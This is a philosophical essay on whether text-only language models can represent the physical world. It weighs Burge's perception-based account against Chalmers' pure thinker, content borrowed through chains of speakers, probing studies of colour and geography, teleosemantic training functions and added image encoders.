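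Burge's remarks to Muñoz-Suárez do not claim that every individual that represents can perceive, which is the only claim that would exclude a text-only model outright. He says that causal relations to the physical environment underlie perceptions and perceptual beliefs, and that they "often" matter to other states because so much of mental life depends on perception. He adds that relations to other people underlie some concepts, especially those we express in language, and that in logic and mathematics the dominant relation is successfully representing the subject matter. *Tyler Burge's Main Claims* (2011), a handout on *Origins of Objectivity*, quotes a general principle that any representational state must be associated with some accurate ones, without mentioning perception.

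Burge does seem to hold that thought about physical things requires perception. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thoughts about water, arthritis and sofas depend on basic perceptual categories, in ways nobody fully understands. In another essay titled *Perception*, Burge describes perception as the ultimate basis for the objectivity of the empirical sciences. But the perception might be the thinker's own or that of the people the thinker learned from. The encyclopedia says that people can come to think about water through contact with it, theorising about it, or communication with others.

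### A mathematician without senses

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, David Chalmers (2024) argues that a being could think without ever having had the capacity to sense. His "pure thinker" has no sight, bodily feeling or mental images. It begins with arithmetic, where it might judge that 1 + 1 = 2 and later prove that there are infinitely many primes. Chalmers finds no contradiction in this, so he takes such a being to be possible unless someone finds a hidden reason it is not.

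One such reason might be that all concepts are built from sensory materials, but Chalmers thinks the evidence on human mathematical concepts counts against this. Another might be that all thought depends on the thinker's environment. Chalmers replies that Burge's arguments show only that the concept *two* *can* depend on surroundings, as when someone relies on a community's use of the word, not that it must.

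This fits what Burge says about mathematics. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia, he also argued that anyone with purely conceptual beliefs must have other beliefs that pick out their objects more directly, as "that red sphere" does compared with "the shortest spy in all the world". He does not limit direct reference to perception, so a pure mathematician could perhaps meet this requirement by thinking directly of the number three.

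We can conceive of a pure thinker, but that does not explain what makes its states about numbers. A calculator also gives correct sums, but people supply what its outputs mean. Suppose the pure thinker conjectures that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n. This is true from 0 to 39, but at 40 the result is 1,681, which is 41 × 41. If the thinker then gives up the conjecture, the natural explanation is that it found out the conjecture was false. We don't need this kind of explanation for a calculator's behaviour. Egan could answer, as she does about vision, that the computation explains the change and that talk of numbers is a gloss. The dispute about whether accuracy explains anything therefore also arises in this case, where constancy plays no part.

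The pure mathematician is therefore a plausible case of representation without perception, and it is consistent with Burge's texts. But the case does not show that a system without perception can represent physical things. Chalmers himself thinks a pure thinker could not fully grasp *red* and could not think about water or Barack Obama as such. It could only form abstract hypotheses, for example that something causes its thoughts.

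### Content borrowed from speakers

Chalmers next gives the pure thinker language. If it receives sentences such as "Obama is from Hawaii", he thinks it can begin to think about Obama, much as people can think about historical figures they know only from reading, because the name reached it through a chain of speakers that starts with Obama. It would still understand "red" only partly, like someone who knows the physics of colour but has always lived in a black and white room.

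Burge's best-known argument supports this kind of borrowing. A patient tells his doctor that the arthritis in his joints has spread to his thigh. He is wrong, because arthritis affects only joints. But his belief is still about arthritis, because he relies on other people's use of the word. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) give the example of enriched uranium. Most people have never been near any, yet they can talk and think about it because of what others have told them. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model is another link in the chain of communication that makes this possible.

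The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller hold the opposite view. In 2020 they imagined a highly intelligent octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands, learns the statistical patterns in the islanders' messages and begins to answer in place of one of them. Because the octopus has never encountered the things the islanders write about, such as coconuts, they deny that its messages mean anything to it. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* reaches a similar conclusion about large language models (LLMs). It argues that most expressions have several possible interpretations, that only a speaker's intentions can determine which one is meant, and that language models have no such intentions.

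Coelho Mollo and Millière can partly avoid that objection because they are mainly concerned with a model's internal states, not with what it means by its words. But a causal chain also connects Obama to a printed biography of him, and nothing in the book thinks about him. A chain of speakers is therefore not enough for a model to represent him, and the model must also do something that the book does not.

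A text-only model would also have to borrow every concept it has of the physical world, whereas Burge's patient borrows one concept and already has perceptions, beliefs and a body that hurts. In a 2026 post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that this complete dependence differs substantially from the biological case. Burge's remarks on communication don't settle whether a system could borrow all of these concepts, since his borrowers are people who can perceive.

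### Colour and space learned from text

A second route to content is through language, whose patterns partly match those in the world. For instance, people tend to mention red and orange together more often than red and green, so a model that learns how words occur together may learn something about how colours are related.

There is good evidence that text-trained models represent the world. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared such models' internal states for colour words with a standard map of how similar colours look to people. The two corresponded, more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. In 2022 Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 some colour names with the numbers that computer screens use for them (red is 255, 0, 0), then asked for the numbers of other colours. They also typed out small grids and taught the model some of the words for positions and directions.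 GPT-3 did well on both tasks and, unlike smaller models, could also handle rotated grids.

In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained simple probes to read the latitude and longitude of places from the internal activity of Llama 2, a family of language models. For the largest model, the probes' R² (1 would be perfect) was 0.91 for places around the world and 0.86 for places in the United States, but only 0.36 for places within New York City. The probes did worse on places in countries left out of their training, so some of their success came from learning which places belong together.

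Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a study of 12 language models and 14 image models in which a linear conversion could match the internal states of one kind to those of the other. The match was closer for larger models. In 2025 Sophie Wang and colleagues reported that telling a text-only model to imagine seeing a scene brought its internal states closer to those of a vision model.

A match in structure between a model's states and the world cannot by itself determine what the states are about. On an exact mirror image of Earth, people would write the same texts as we do but use "left" for the side we call right. A model trained there would have the same internal structure as one trained here. If the two models' states are about different directions, the difference must come from their connection to different speakers. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more generally that matches between two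 structures are too easy to find to be enough for representation.

Matching words to images does not remove the difficulty. The computer scientist Anders Søgaard proposed that a system could give its words reference by learning to convert a language model's states into a vision model's. *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics* (2023) rejects the proposal. Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that connecting one set of numbers to another does not explain how either is about anything.

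### Functions given by training

The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) combines two conditions from teleosemantics. To represent something in the world, a state must carry information about it and must have been selected because it carries that information. Text meets the first condition indirectly, since the people who wrote it were dealing with the world. The second condition distinguishes a language model from a book, because training changes what the model does with its information.

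Learning to predict text seems to give a model's states functions that concern only text. But developers usually train the model further on people's rankings of its answers for qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this stage favours states that help to produce true answers. On their view, if such a state later leads to a falsehood about uranium, it has failed in its function and misrepresents uranium.

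*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that this training directs a model's states towards what people believe rather than towards the world. Suppose the people ranking the answers all falsely believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. They will reward the model for saying so. A state that leads to this answer might misrepresent the wall, or it might correctly represent what people believe about the wall. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that the people were told to reward true answers, but then the standard depends partly on the developers' intentions. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, likewise objects that the model's history of selection depends on human raters for its connection to the world.

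The objection is weaker where training does not rely on anyone's opinion, as when developers reward models for programs that pass tests or for mathematical answers that a computer can check. A faulty program would not pass just because everyone shared a mistaken belief. But these successes mostly concern mathematics and code, for which Burge's view may not require perception.

Similarly, a model trained only on lists of Othello moves developed internal states that track the pieces on the board, and these states affect which moves it predicts. Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively suggest that prediction alone can give such states the function of tracking the board. But Othello's rules fully determine which moves are legal, whereas no such rules connect sentences about cups to cups.

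Burge would reject this route because he denies that any function of this kind is sufficient for accuracy conditions. He could still accept that a model gets content from speakers, provided the model was already capable of thought.

### One fact in many wordings

A text-only model receives no light, but it faces a form of the underdetermination problem. Suppose two witnesses on opposite sides of a road see a car pass. The one facing north writes that it came from her left, and the one facing south writes that it came from his right. Both are reporting that the car came from the west. If both had written "from the left", they would have reported opposite directions.

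A model must combine the word with the witness's position to recover the direction, much as vision must combine luminance with evidence about the illumination. The task meets both conditions that separate constancy from mere invariance. The model must give the same answer when the words differ only because the viewpoint does, and a different answer when the word is the same but the fact has changed. A good test would be whether both reports produce the same internal state for *from the west* and that state also affects later answers, such as whether the setting sun was in the driver's eyes.

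The geographical evidence suggests this but does not establish it. Gurnee and Tegmark used probes to read a place's location from a language model's activations, and the probes did about equally well whether or not the prompt asked where the place was. Putting random words before the name made them much less accurate. But random words do not suggest a different location, so if the probes had stayed accurate, that would have shown only that the model tolerates noise. A more informative test would check whether the probes give different locations for "Paris" in a story about France and in one about Texas.

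Even a perfect result would not be perceptual constancy in Burge's sense, because perception turns registration into representation, while a reader who works out the car's direction starts from reports that already have content. If the reports have no content for the model, it might only be grouping texts in a way that matches the facts, and a model on the mirror-image planet would group them the same way. Recovering one fact from many wordings is therefore evidence that a model's states are about the car rather than the sentences, but only if something else, such as a link to speakers, connects those states to the world.

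### Adding an image encoder

Engineers can attach an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into lists of numbers, to a text-only model, which processes those numbers along with words. In 2023 Jack Merullo and colleagues found that a simple linear conversion between a vision model and a language model was often enough to produce accurate captions.

Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that adding images automatically connects a model to the world. CLIP, for example, learned to match captions with pictures, and Coelho Mollo and Millière see nothing in that training that would give its states the function of representing the world accurately. They conclude that a text-only model trained for truthfulness may be a better candidate for representing the world than a model that receives images.

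Chalmers notes that engineers could write out the contents of an image file as text and give it to a text-only model. A powerful enough model might process the file as well as a model that takes images directly, and it is then hard to see why only one of them should have sensory representations. Chalmers tentatively suggests that a text-only model that handles such input well has a kind of sense.

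Burge's account suggests a more definite test, because it doesn't depend on the file format. The test is whether the system can tell a white cup in the shade from a dark grey cup in the sun when both send the same light to the camera. If the encoder does this and passes the result to the language model, it supplies the constancy and the language model uses it. If neither part does it, adding the encoder has given the model more to register but no constancy.

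A camera could also give the model a new way to refer to things. Chalmers notes that a thinker with only language can take up someone else's phrase "that person", but cannot single out a person by perceiving them. A model connected to a live camera has its own causal link to a cup in front of it, and the *this* in Burge's *this F* requires such a link.

The model's written answers may reveal little of this change. Chalmers reports that versions of GPT-4 with and without image input scored about the same on standardised exams, and Cojocariu argues that no test in language can distinguish a real connection to the world from great skill with words. Behaviour outside language could be more informative. In their 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to newer models that learn from images, language and a robot's movements together, so training keeps some internal states because they help the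 robot act successfully.

Such a robot could also use its camera to check what it has read. If a text describes a cup as white and the camera shows a grey one in good light, the robot can correct the description. A text-only model can correct a text only by using other texts.
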